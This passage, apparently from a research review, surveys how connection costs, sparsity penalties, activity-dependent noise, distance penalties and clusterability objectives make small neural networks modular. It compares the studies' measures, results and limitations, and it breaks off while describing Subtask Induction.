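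This score can't be compared directly with Neural Sculpting's success rates. Zhou and colleagues did not test Neural Sculpting, and their tasks used continuous functions and noisy data, whereas the Boolean networks trained on complete truth tables. But partial credit is more informative than counting successes and failures, because a network that misses one edge in twenty would fail an exact-match test, as would one that finds nothing.

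Zhou and colleagues also tested what the hidden units do. They replaced part of the network's hidden activity with activity from a different input, then checked whether the output changed as it would if the corresponding intermediate value in the reference graph were replaced. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. For the two second-level values in one task, LeWi scored 0.51 in the third hidden layer, and ordinary dense networks scored 0.25 and 0.28. Networks with the reference graph's wiring built in scored only 0.52 and 0.48. Some of the shortfall may come from difficulty finding the right part of the hidden activity to replace. But a network can also have exactly the expected wiring and still compute somewhat different intermediate results.

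## Do changing goals, connection costs, sparsity or noise produce modules?

All four pressures have produced modules in small networks without anyone specifying what the modules should be. The results are clearest for connection costs and for noise that grows with a unit's activity, and most mixed for changing goals. The modules often match the parts of the task, but connection costs can also make a network look modular when its task has no parts.

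### Goals that change but share sub-problems

Much of this work began in biology. Living things contain many modules, but the networks that researchers evolved on computers were usually not modular. In simulated evolution, a computer scores a population of networks on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations.

*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share the same sub-problems. In one task, a network received a picture of eight pixels, and each half could contain a pattern counted as an object. The goal alternated between reporting whether both halves contained an object and reporting whether at least one did. A network with a separate detector for each half can adapt by changing only the few weights that combine the two answers.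 In the simulations, networks evolved such detectors when the goal kept changing, but not when it was fixed. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the changes guide the population towards a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that the networks in this region are modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and also suggests why changing goals can speed up evolution.

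Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found it in simulations of the same task, but it was weak when the goals changed slowly. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of gene networks whose target patterns alternated over time, in which modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. It did not increase even when only half of the genes took part in the changing contest, so the result may not be due to the whole target changing at once and leaving no shared part.

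An informal attempt to repeat the eight-pixel experiment also produced tangled networks, whether the goal changed or not. It covered a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules, though it did not copy the original set-up exactly. One possible explanation is that alternating between the same two goals can also favour a tangled network that happens to need very few changes to switch between them. Using a new combination of the same sub-problems each time the goal changes would help rule this out.

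All these simulations used evolution, but an informal experiment used gradient training on pairs of handwritten digits. Some networks were trained only to add the two digits, x + y. Others were trained to compute ax + by, where a and b were random whole numbers that changed every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes, a and b were both 1. The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activities changed, relative to their size. In a perfectly divided network, the units for the other digit would not change.

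The average movement was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak because there were only about four runs of each kind, and the network failed to learn in some of the runs with changing goals. The experimenter was also unhappy with the measure, since a network could score lower just because more of its activity stays the same for every image.

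### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues then kept the goal fixed and added a cost for connections. Their networks, which had up to 14 hidden units, had to report whether both halves of the picture contained an object, for all 256 possible pictures. The cost was the sum of the squared connection lengths, with the hidden units placed to minimize this sum. Accuracy always affected which networks survived, but the cost did so only a quarter of the time. Each of the 50 runs evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

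| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with the left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

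To find out why the connection cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity. Some networks were perfectly accurate at every level of modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone does little to favor modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Neural Sculpting relies on the same idea when it looks for the smallest network that can do a task. The networks that evolved with a connection cost may also have been more accurate because they had fewer weights to optimize.

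Several controls support this explanation. The results were similar when the cost was simply the number of connections, and when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs so that the two halves were no longer side by side. Replacing the cost with a random number did not help. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not help either, and did not even reduce the number of connections. The networks apparently need selection for low cost, not just random loss of connections.

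*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the same cost produces hierarchy. The main task had eight inputs and one output. One way to solve it is to apply AND to each neighbouring pair of inputs, XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1) to each pair of results, and then AND to the last two. A gate counted as solved if some unit's output was above a threshold whenever the gate's answer was 1 and below it whenever the answer was 0, or the reverse.

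Networks that evolved with a connection cost were more hierarchical and more modular, and they solved more of the gates. Those without a cost tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer. Hierarchy could have been a side effect of modularity, so the researchers also evolved networks with a connection cost and a reward for low modularity. These were no more modular than the networks without a cost, but they were more hierarchical, solved more gates and adapted to a new task faster.

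The connection cost therefore seems to favour hierarchy directly, but it is less clear that hierarchy explains the faster adaptation. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity could account for some or all of it, because a network with fewer connections has fewer to readjust.

### Why L1 removes weights and L2 only shrinks them

Gradient training can't directly minimize the number of connections. Shrinking a weight doesn't change the count until the weight reaches zero, so the count has no useful gradient. The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss.

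Suppose the data alone would give a weight w a positive value c, and the loss for moving away from it is ½(w − c)². This loss pulls the weight back towards c with a force of c − w, which rises to c as the weight shrinks to zero. An L1 penalty of 0.5 × |w| pushes the weight towards zero with a constant force of 0.5, so if c is less than 0.5, the weight shrinks to zero and stays there. An L2 penalty of 0.5 × w² pushes with a force of w, which fades as the weight shrinks, so the weight never reaches zero.

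| Value preferred by the data | Result with L1 | Result with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

Unlike L2, L1 also discourages blending, because spreading a connection over two units increases the L1 penalty. If we rotate a pair of weights from 1 and 0 to about 0.71 each, the sum of their squares stays at 1, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41.

### Five tasks in one network

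In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units on five arithmetic rules at once. The inputs were two seven-bit numbers, a and b. The network had to output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), using a separate group of outputs for each.

Shi and colleagues then measured how much each weight mattered to each rule, either by removing the weight or by estimating the effect of removal from slopes. They ignored a weight's effect on a rule unless it was in the top quarter for that rule and layer. The remaining effects, adjusted for the size of each rule's outputs, become shares p1 to p5 that add up to 1. Each weight then gets the score

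z = (p1² + p2² + p3² + p4² + p5² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. The specialisation score is the average over all the weights, with more important weights counting more. Shi and colleagues call it M, but it is unrelated to Neural Sculpting's partition score.

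For the weights leading into the third hidden layer, the median specialisation score over 30 runs was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.883 with a strong one. Doubling the strong penalty made little difference (0.874). With the strong penalty, the median rose gradually, from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. The first layer of weights remained much less specialised.

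An L2 penalty with the same multiplier as the L1 penalty produced less specialisation in the deeper layers. This agrees with the argument about zeros, but L2 may have produced less partly because it was weaker. For a weight of 0.1, the L2 penalty is a tenth the size of the L1 penalty.

Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several rules need, while later layers make the rules easier to separate. The wiring may also explain part of the difference. A weight leading into the third hidden layer can affect the outputs only through the unit it feeds into. If the penalty leaves that unit connected to only one rule's outputs, all the weights leading into it score 1. Weights in the first layer reach the outputs through many more units, so they are less likely to affect only one rule's outputs.

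To extract the part of the network for one rule, the researchers kept the top quarter of weights for that rule in each layer, except those with practically no effect, and set the rest to zero. Because of that exception, the parts were much smaller under a strong penalty. The smallest part for a(a + b) contained about 1.1% of the network's weights. Most parts largely kept their accuracy on their own rule and did worse on the others. Results were similar with logic rules, with pairs of digit images and in a small transformer, although the drop on other rules varied.

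Lepori and colleagues showed that a mask can sometimes find a working subnetwork even in a random network. This is less of a worry here because Shi and colleagues chose weights by their individual effects and did not train the masks for accuracy. But they measured accuracy as the share of binary digits that are correct, so a part that has completely lost a rule can still get many digits right by chance. The full networks were also imperfect, and the worst got only 78% of the digits right for a(a + b).

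The researchers also tried to influence the modules by giving one rule five times as much weight in the loss. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising either square improved accuracy on that rule but lowered it on the others on average, and emphasising a + b lowered accuracy even on addition itself. Giving a task more weight therefore does not reliably give it its own module.

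### Recombining the parts

Shi and colleagues next tested whether the extracted parts could work together without retraining. They computed a(a + b) in two ways:

- The addition part computed a + b. The researchers rounded its outputs to 0 or 1 and passed them, together with a, to the multiplication part.
- The squaring part computed a² and the multiplication part computed ab. The researchers rounded both results and passed them to the addition part.

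With the two strongest penalties, both methods did at least as well as the full network's output for a(a + b). Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger.

This shows that the parts still work on numbers produced by other parts, but it is weaker evidence that the network contains reusable modules. Each part's inputs and outputs have the same format as the whole network's, so the researchers could also have run the full network twice, once to add and once to multiply. They didn't compare the recombined parts with this, only with the full network's direct answer and the part extracted for a(a + b). Csordás and colleagues suggested that networks fail to reuse an adder because they would have to pass new numbers to it in the right format. In this experiment, the researchers passed the numbers between parts themselves, so it doesn't show whether the trained network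 uses its addition and multiplication weights to compute a(a + b).

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added random noise to the output h of every hidden unit during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, every unit gets the same amount of noise. With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to the size of the output, as in the Poisson statistics that describe the firing of some real neurons. With α = 2, the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the size of the output.

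The noise from one layer adds an expected squared error to the inputs of the next:

error = σ² × the sum, over all edges, of w² × |h|^α

Here w is an edge's weight, h is the output of the unit the edge comes from, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The table shows the total error that the first hidden layer passes to the second in the AND/OR networks from the start of this report. The values are calculated from this formula with σ = 0.1 and averaged over the truth table.

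| Noise | Separate halves | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Poisson-like (α = 1) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Proportional to activity (α = 2) | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Constant noise favours the blended network, because its first-layer units have larger outputs and smaller outgoing weights. When noise grows with a unit's output, the blended network is worse off, because its units carry values that the next layer has to cancel. With α = 2, rescaling a ReLU unit can't reduce the error, since doubling its output and halving its outgoing weights leaves w² × h² unchanged.

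When noise is constant (α = 0), the formula is an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. Mixing units by rotation doesn't change this penalty, so Qian and colleagues expected constant noise not to produce modules.

They tested this on a task with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output was a different random curve of one input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units and used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. When the researchers grouped units with similar incoming weights, they found four clear groups with α = 1 and α = 2 but none with α = 0. A linear network did not become modular even with α = 2.

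Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the predictions worse. To avoid this trade-off, Qian and colleagues removed the noise and added the sum in the formula to the loss as a penalty, which also produced four modules. Penalising activity alone worked too, but left some units permanently inactive. The sum penalty had less effect in networks with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs.

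Dropout also produced modular wiring in their experiments. Switching off a unit creates an error as large as its activity, so dropout behaves like noise with α = 2. This may help explain why the networks trained with dropout in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* were easier to divide into clusters.

An L1 penalty did not do as well in Qian and colleagues' experiments as in Shi and colleagues'. In a linear network with one hidden layer, it made the wiring sparse but not modular. In a deeper network, it made the wiring too sparse to count modules reliably. The two studies also measured different things, since Qian and colleagues looked at the wiring and Shi and colleagues measured what individual weights did.

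Qian and colleagues then trained networks without noise, using either their penalty or L2. When tested with noise, the networks trained with the new penalty made smaller errors, provided they had seen enough training data to become modular. A blended network relies on unwanted influences cancelling exactly, like the four routes from x1 to b3 in the AND/OR example, and noise disturbs the cancellation. But the penalty is an estimate of the error that noise causes, so some of the robustness might come from the penalty rather than the modules.

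Their result on new combinations comes from a different experiment, in which networks learned a function of two inputs from points where both had the same sign. Networks that processed the inputs separately before combining them did almost as well on points with opposite signs, while fully connected networks did much worse. The researchers built this separation in by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that modules produced by noise have the same benefit. Even with the separation built in, two or three of 20 networks learned a different function that fitted the training points but failed on the new ones.

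Noise may also strengthen other pressures toward modularity. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* simulated gene networks that evolved first to produce one pattern of activity and then to produce two. After this change, modularity increased more in sparser networks and in networks whose starting states were randomly disturbed more often.

### Do the modules match the task?

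A connection cost can produce modular wiring even when a task has no modules. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from all of them. The cost still increased Q, but by less than in the task with two halves.

A likely reason is that networks with fewer connections tend to be more modular and more hierarchical even when they are not selected for any task. Mengistu and colleagues found this by generating 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections. A high score for either property may therefore show only that a network is sparse. Clune and colleagues found better evidence, a left-right split that matches how the task divides the inputs, but it appeared in only 56% of the networks with a connection cost.

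The specialisation score measures whether weights serve just one of the five rules the researchers chose, so it can't reveal modules that correspond to anything else. It can also penalise reuse. If a network had one multiplier used for ab, a², b² and a(a + b), the weights in that multiplier would matter to four rules and score close to zero. A network with a separate multiplier for each rule would score higher, although the shared multiplier is closer to a hierarchically modular solution.

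Task demands seem to affect which modules form. In *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture*, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent networks that learned several tasks. According to Shi and colleagues, Wu's team linked modularity to the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity and the way its connections grew. When Wu's team kept the learned pattern of connections but reset the weights and retrained the network, the pattern improved learning, especially in networks with limited capacity.

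The best evidence that a pressure can find a task's own modules comes from two further tests by Qian and colleagues. In one, two of the four functions took mixtures of two inputs. The network trained with the new penalty mixed those inputs in the first layer and then kept four separate groups. In the other, the task mixed the outputs of two functions, and the network kept four groups until the last layer. In both tests, the network mixed values only where the task required it. However, these tasks had very little hierarchy, and none of their sub-functions was as complex as the reused ones in Neural Sculpting's Boolean tasks.

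Finding the modules also required a number of training examples that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a particular input, a network needs examples close enough together to compare. Qian and colleagues estimate that if a function of one input needs m examples, finding the modules in a task with D inputs needs roughly D × m^D. If m is 10, that is 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. A learner given the task's division into modules in advance could need as few as ten examples.

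## What happens when training penalises distance or links between groups?

These penalties usually make a network's wiring easier to divide into groups, but often make the network less accurate. Whether the resulting groups do different jobs is less certain. The best evidence that they do comes from penalties on distance, which have produced groups that match parts of the task nobody had specified. Penalising links between fixed groups has separated the wiring, but it hasn't clearly led the groups to do different jobs.

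### Giving every unit a position

Clune and colleagues put a cost on connection length in simulated evolution. Liu and colleagues use a similar cost in ordinary gradient training, in a method they call brain-inspired modular training. It has three parts:

1. Give every unit a position. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced units, and the rows are stacked a fixed distance apart.
2. Add a penalty to the loss for every weight, in proportion to the length of its edge.
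3. Every so often, swap units within a layer if this lowers the penalty.

The loss is

loss = prediction error + λ × (the sum of d × |w| over all edges + y × the sum of |b| over all units)

Here w is an edge's weight, b is the constant a unit adds, and y is the distance between rows. An edge's length is d = A × (sideways gap) + y, where positions in a row run from 0 to 1. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and A sets how much sideways distance matters. If A is 0, all edges are equally long and the method becomes an ordinary L1 penalty.

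In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1. An edge with a weight of 0.5 and a sideways gap of 0.05 has a length of 0.2, so it adds 0.1 to the sum. With a gap of 0.8, the same weight has a length of 1.7 and adds 0.85. The penalty therefore pushes the long edge's weight towards zero 8.5 times as hard, and the edge remains only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset this.

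The next table shows the penalty for the two AND/OR networks, with neighbouring units a quarter of a row apart. It counts only the weights and leaves out λ.

| Penalty | Separate halves | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 18 | 38 |
| L1 | 18 | 34 |
| Distance | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| Distance, after swapping b1 with b2 and b3 with b4 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

All of these penalties favour the separate halves, the distance penalty most strongly. The last row shows why swaps help. Unit b2 is the only one that feeds y1, so it belongs directly below y1. The swap leaves the outputs unchanged, but gradient descent can't make it without first weakening connections that work. To save time, Liu and colleagues try swaps only for the units with the largest total weights, and only once every 200 training steps.

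Because units can swap places, the penalty mainly discourages wiring that stays long in every ordering of the units. Two separate halves can sit side by side with short edges, but the blended network has long edges however its units are arranged.

### Formulas, classification and a transformer

Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the method on eight tasks. Errors on the formulas and the regression task are mean squared errors.

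| Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | error 0.0058 | error 0.0074 |
| Formulas that share squares | error 0.000011 | error 0.000085 |
| Formula with an intermediate sum | error 0.00012 | error 0.0013 |
| Two interlocking crescents of points | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% |
| Combining reorderings of four objects | 100% | 100% |
| Regression from one example (transformer) | error 0.000072 | error 0.00018 |
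| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The three formula tasks each had a known structure. In the first, one output depended on x2 and x4 and the other on x1 and x3, and the network split into two parallel parts. In the second, the outputs were x1², x1² + x2² and x1² + x2² + x3². One hidden layer ended up with three active units, one for each square, so the network computed x1² once and used it for all three outputs. In the third, the output was √((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²), and one layer narrowed to a single active unit whose activity closely followed the sum under the root.

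This is good evidence that the method can find a task's own structure, including reuse and hierarchy, because the penalty contains no information about the formulas. But the method made the error 28% higher on the first task, about eight times as high on the second and about 11 times as high on the third. Even on the third, the typical error was only about 0.04, on outputs that can reach 2.8.

After training on the crescent task, only six hidden units remained active, few enough for the researchers to write out the whole network as a formula. The transformer received a number and its product with an unknown multiplier, then had to multiply a new number by the same multiplier. Certain pairs of units together held the multiplier, though no single unit did. Sparse wiring made the relevant units easy to find, but working out what they encoded took further analysis.

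In modular addition, the network formed three tree-shaped modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. Removing one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A majority vote should lose less accuracy than that when one voter is removed, so each module probably supplies part of the evidence. Most people would not have listed these modules beforehand as sub-functions of the task. The modules also vary between runs. Random changes of about one millionth to the initial weights noticeably changed the wiring, although most of the modules stayed in place.

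In the task of combining reorderings, the network used nine active units to represent each reordering. These reorderings can also be represented by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, and the matching count suggested that the network might have learned those matrices. But when the researchers tried to convert the matrices into the units' values with a linear map, the best fit left an error of 56%. The network had learned something else, perhaps a mixture of several representations.

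In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network that had 400 units on a square grid and learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. They grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task, without using their positions. Units in the same group sat much closer together than in 10,000 random rearrangements. An L1 penalty alone didn't produce this pattern, but position has no meaning in a network trained with L1, so that network could contain the same groups in scattered order. The team didn't remove any groups to see which tasks the network then performed worse.

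### Modules that steer an agent

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested what the modules do using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agents moved around small grids. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another task added a third dimension, and in another the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys.

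To induce modules, the researchers kept the swaps and the distance penalty but made each edge's penalty logarithmic, roughly ln(d × |w| + 1), where d is the edge's length and w is its weight. For edges of length 1, an L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. The logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight, so it is smaller when the same total weight is spread over fewer edges. After training, they removed the smallest weights and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

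To detect the modules, Soligo and colleagues started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves units between groups to raise Q and doesn't require the number of groups in advance. On these networks it tended to split modules between layers, so they assigned the input units last and then merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One score is isolation, the share of a group's connection weight that stays inside it. The other measures agreement with a second grouping, based on which units are active together. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average, but some improvement was certain because the algorithm accepts only merges that raise the sum.

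To find out what each module did, the researchers changed its weights and observed the agent for 10,000 episodes. Setting every weight in a module to −50 was meant to disable it. In one three-dimensional network, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. A more weakly penalised network separated less cleanly, with drops of 91% for one direction and 42% for the other.

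These results are weaker than they first appear, because if a module includes the outputs for "up" and "down", large negative weights into those outputs will suppress the moves whatever the rest of the module does. The agent's remaining moves are better evidence. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module lowered the success rate but didn't raise the share of moves that ended in failure, so the other modules could evidently still steer without it.

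At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters. More worryingly, at high penalty strengths the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, so a penalty can make a network tidier by making it ignore relevant information.

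The sparse wiring also exposed a fault in an agent trained to play the video game Pong, which kept strong connections to the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a useful clue, but one that would fail against a different opponent. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the agent, with only a small loss in performance. The agent had formed only one module, so the benefit here came from having few connections to inspect.

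### Penalising how hard the network is to divide

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* tested two ways to promote clusterability directly. One is a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering. If a network consists of k separate parts, the k smallest eigenvalues are zero, and if a few weak edges join the parts, those eigenvalues are small. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one edge, the second-smallest eigenvalue is about 0.20, and it would be 0 without that edge. In most cases the eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so gradient training can lower them.

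The researchers penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. They put the weights into a standard form before computing the eigenvalues, so that a ReLU network couldn't lower the penalty just by rescaling its units. They tested the penalty on digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 64 units, and averaged the results over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
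|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but shuffled copies of the same networks had even lower n-cuts. The penalty had evidently changed the mix of large and small weights, and their arrangement in the network was worse than random. Only combining the penalty with pruning gave networks that were clearly better than their shuffled copies, and this raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%. The paper describes this as little loss in accuracy, but the increase seems large for such an easy task.

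The other method changes only the initial weights. It gives each hidden unit one of ten tags at random, then multiplies every weight between units with different tags by 0.6 and every weight between units with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.

This worked much better in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones. After pruning, fully connected digit classifiers had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary initial weights and 9.20 for shuffled copies, and their accuracy was almost unchanged at 98.3%. In pruned convolutional networks, the n-cut was no better than in shuffled copies, though the researchers used a gentler setting for these networks.

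The small loss in performance is less impressive because the tags were random, so the groups initially had nothing to do with the task. A large network may be able to learn the digits while keeping most of its initial grouping, and the researchers didn't test whether the groups came to do different things.

### Penalising links between fixed groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, also chose their groups without considering the task. They divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units and matched each block with one in the next layer. They had tried choosing groups by spectral clustering, using either the weights or how the weights changed during training. The latter gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared after training with the penalty.

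Their measure of clusterability is

C = (the sum of w² over edges inside groups) / (the sum of w² over all edges)

The training loss is the ordinary loss minus λ × C, so training favours weight inside the groups over links between them. With k equal groups, C is about 1/k for random weights. Between the two hidden layers of the AND/OR networks, C is 1 for the separate halves and 0.69 for the blended network. Squaring the weights penalises one large link between groups more than several small ones with the same total size. L1 penalises both cases equally, and Soligo and colleagues' logarithm penalises the several small links more.

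Golechha and colleagues tried this on fully connected digit classifiers, convolutional networks for small photographs, a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, and GPT-2 small, a language model they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. An ordinary photograph classifier scored only about 0.6 with two groups, where chance gives 0.5. The addition transformer solved its task with every part completely divided.

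They measured the gain in interpretability in three ways:

- **One group on.** They switched off all the other groups in a layer to see whether one was enough for a given class of image.
- **One group off.** They switched off a single group to see whether the class needed it.
- **Circuit size.** They removed connections that didn't matter for a class and counted what was left.

In the photograph classifier, one group seemed both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular network. The modular network's circuits are probably smaller partly because the penalty leaves fewer strong links for a circuit to include.

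For GPT-2, the researchers took text that the model predicted correctly and counted how many of four groups failed on each sample when used without the other three. All four failed on about 30% of the samples in the ordinary model, but on only about 1% in the modular one. This shows that the modular model's groups depend less on one another, but not that they have different functions, because several groups may be able to handle the same sample. The rest of the model also kept running and may have contributed much to the correct predictions.

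The early version of the paper concluded that the groups specialise, but the July 2025 version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that the modular models did not show more task specialisation, though they formed smaller circuits.

### Can training raise the score without separating the functions?

That revision supports a general objection to these methods. A modularity score measures how a network is wired, so training that rewards the score may raise it without making each group specialise. A penalty that kept 90% of the connections inside two equal groups would give a Q of 0.4, and Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation even at higher values.

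In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested Golechha and colleagues' penalty on photographs from 100 classes. They recorded which of four groups responded most strongly to each image, then calculated how much this reveals about the image's class, a measure called mutual information. Its maximum for four groups is about 1.39.

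| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information | Extra damage to a group's own classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 points |
| Penalty on links between groups | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 points |
| Competition between groups | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 points |

Measured by mutual information, the penalty had almost no effect. The last row shows Rossigneux and Haroun's alternative, which leaves the weights unpenalised. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active. The loss rewards a clear choice of group for each image and equal use of the groups overall, without using the class labels.

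The last column shows how specialised the groups were. The researchers assigned each class to the group that responded to it most often, removed each group in turn, and compared the drop in accuracy on its own classes with the drop on the others. The penalised network was the most specialised of the three, although most of the classes were assigned to a few of its groups. The competing groups were barely more specialised than those of the ordinary network. In the next layer, however, the competing groups were the most specialised, with a gap of 18.2 points between the two drops, compared with 13.9 for the penalised network and 6.8 for the ordinary one.

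The objection also applies to the alternative, because its loss directly encourages different images to activate different groups. A high mutual information score is therefore partly a result of training for it. The removal test is fairer because none of the methods optimised it, but its rankings differ between layers. At most, the evidence shows that the penalty doesn't reliably create specialists.

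This objection applies less to distance penalties, because they don't reward a modularity score. They can still produce misleadingly simple wiring, as with the neglected obstacles. But when the wiring also matches the intermediate results of a formula, the penalty alone can't explain the match.

### How this compares with pruning

The methods differ in what someone has to choose before training, and in what they give up.

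| Method | Chosen in advance | What the modules matched | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Sculpting | Required accuracy, pruning steps, detection thresholds | Sub-functions of Boolean tasks, separate digits | Limited by the required accuracy |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Layout of the units, strength of the penalty | Parts of formulas | None to 0.5 points on classification, higher error on formulas |
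| Distance penalty for agents | Layout of the units, strength of the penalty | Directions of movement | 0.8% to 12.5% of successes |
| Eigenvalue penalty | Which eigenvalues to penalise, strength of the penalty | Not tested | 3.8 points with pruning |
| Tagged initial weights | Number of groups and their members | Not tested | Almost none |
| Penalty on links between groups | Number of groups and their members, strength of the penalty | No consistent match | About 1 point on photographs |

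Neural Sculpting fixes the accuracy and prunes the network to find how small it can become. With a penalty, the researcher instead chooses how strongly to penalise each connection and accepts whatever accuracy results. This takes much less computation, because one training run replaces the many rounds of retraining that pruning needs. But finding a good penalty strength may take several runs, and the right strength for one task may be wrong for another.

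For an unfamiliar task, fixing the groups in advance is a bigger drawback. Four equal blocks can't fit a task with three sub-functions of different sizes unless some blocks share work or split it. Neural Sculpting and the distance penalties don't fix the number or size of the modules in advance.

Pruning also separates two parts of a network more reliably than a penalty alone, because it can remove every path between them. Liu and colleagues draw every weight in their diagrams, but the networks look sparse because the lines for the smallest weights are too thin to see. Those weights can still have some influence, especially if many of them lead to the same unit. Soligo and colleagues used a distance penalty to shape the network and then deleted the weakest weights. This pruning step would be a sensible addition to the other penalties too.

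## Can part of a trained network be copied to bias a new one?

Copying part of a trained network can bias a new one, at least when both have the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues copied between 3% and 15% of a trained network's weights into a new network. In one experiment, the new network learned an arithmetic rule from far fewer examples, and in another it relied more on shape when classifying images. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from copying the right part, because copying random parts of the same network also helped. Later experiments with language models give better evidence on this point, but they suggest that the advantage can fade with more training.

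### Isolating one subtask

Zhang and colleagues call their method Subtask Induction. It starts with a trained network, the donor, and a set of examples of one subtask. As in Csordás and colleagues' search for masks, the donor's weights stay fixed while training adjusts a number s for each weight, to reduce the error on the subtask plus a penalty for keeping weights. But instead of keeping or dropping each weight at random during the search, Subtask Induction multiplies it by

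1/(1 + e^(−βs)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. At first β is 1, and the multiplier changes gradually with s. β then grows by a fixed percentage after each pass through the data until it reaches 100, which pushes most multipliers close to 0 or 1.

| s | Multiplier at β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

The final mask keeps every weight whose s is above zero and sets the others to zero. Every s starts at −0.1, so a weight is kept only if training raises its s above zero.

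### Copying the part

Next, the researchers create a new network with random weights and the same architecture. They overwrite the weights inside the mask with the donor's, freeze those, and train the rest on the new task. Training looks for the new weights that minimise

L(γ × donor's weights + (1 − γ) × new weights),

where L is the loss on the new task, and γ is 1 for each weight inside the mask and 0 for each weight outside it.

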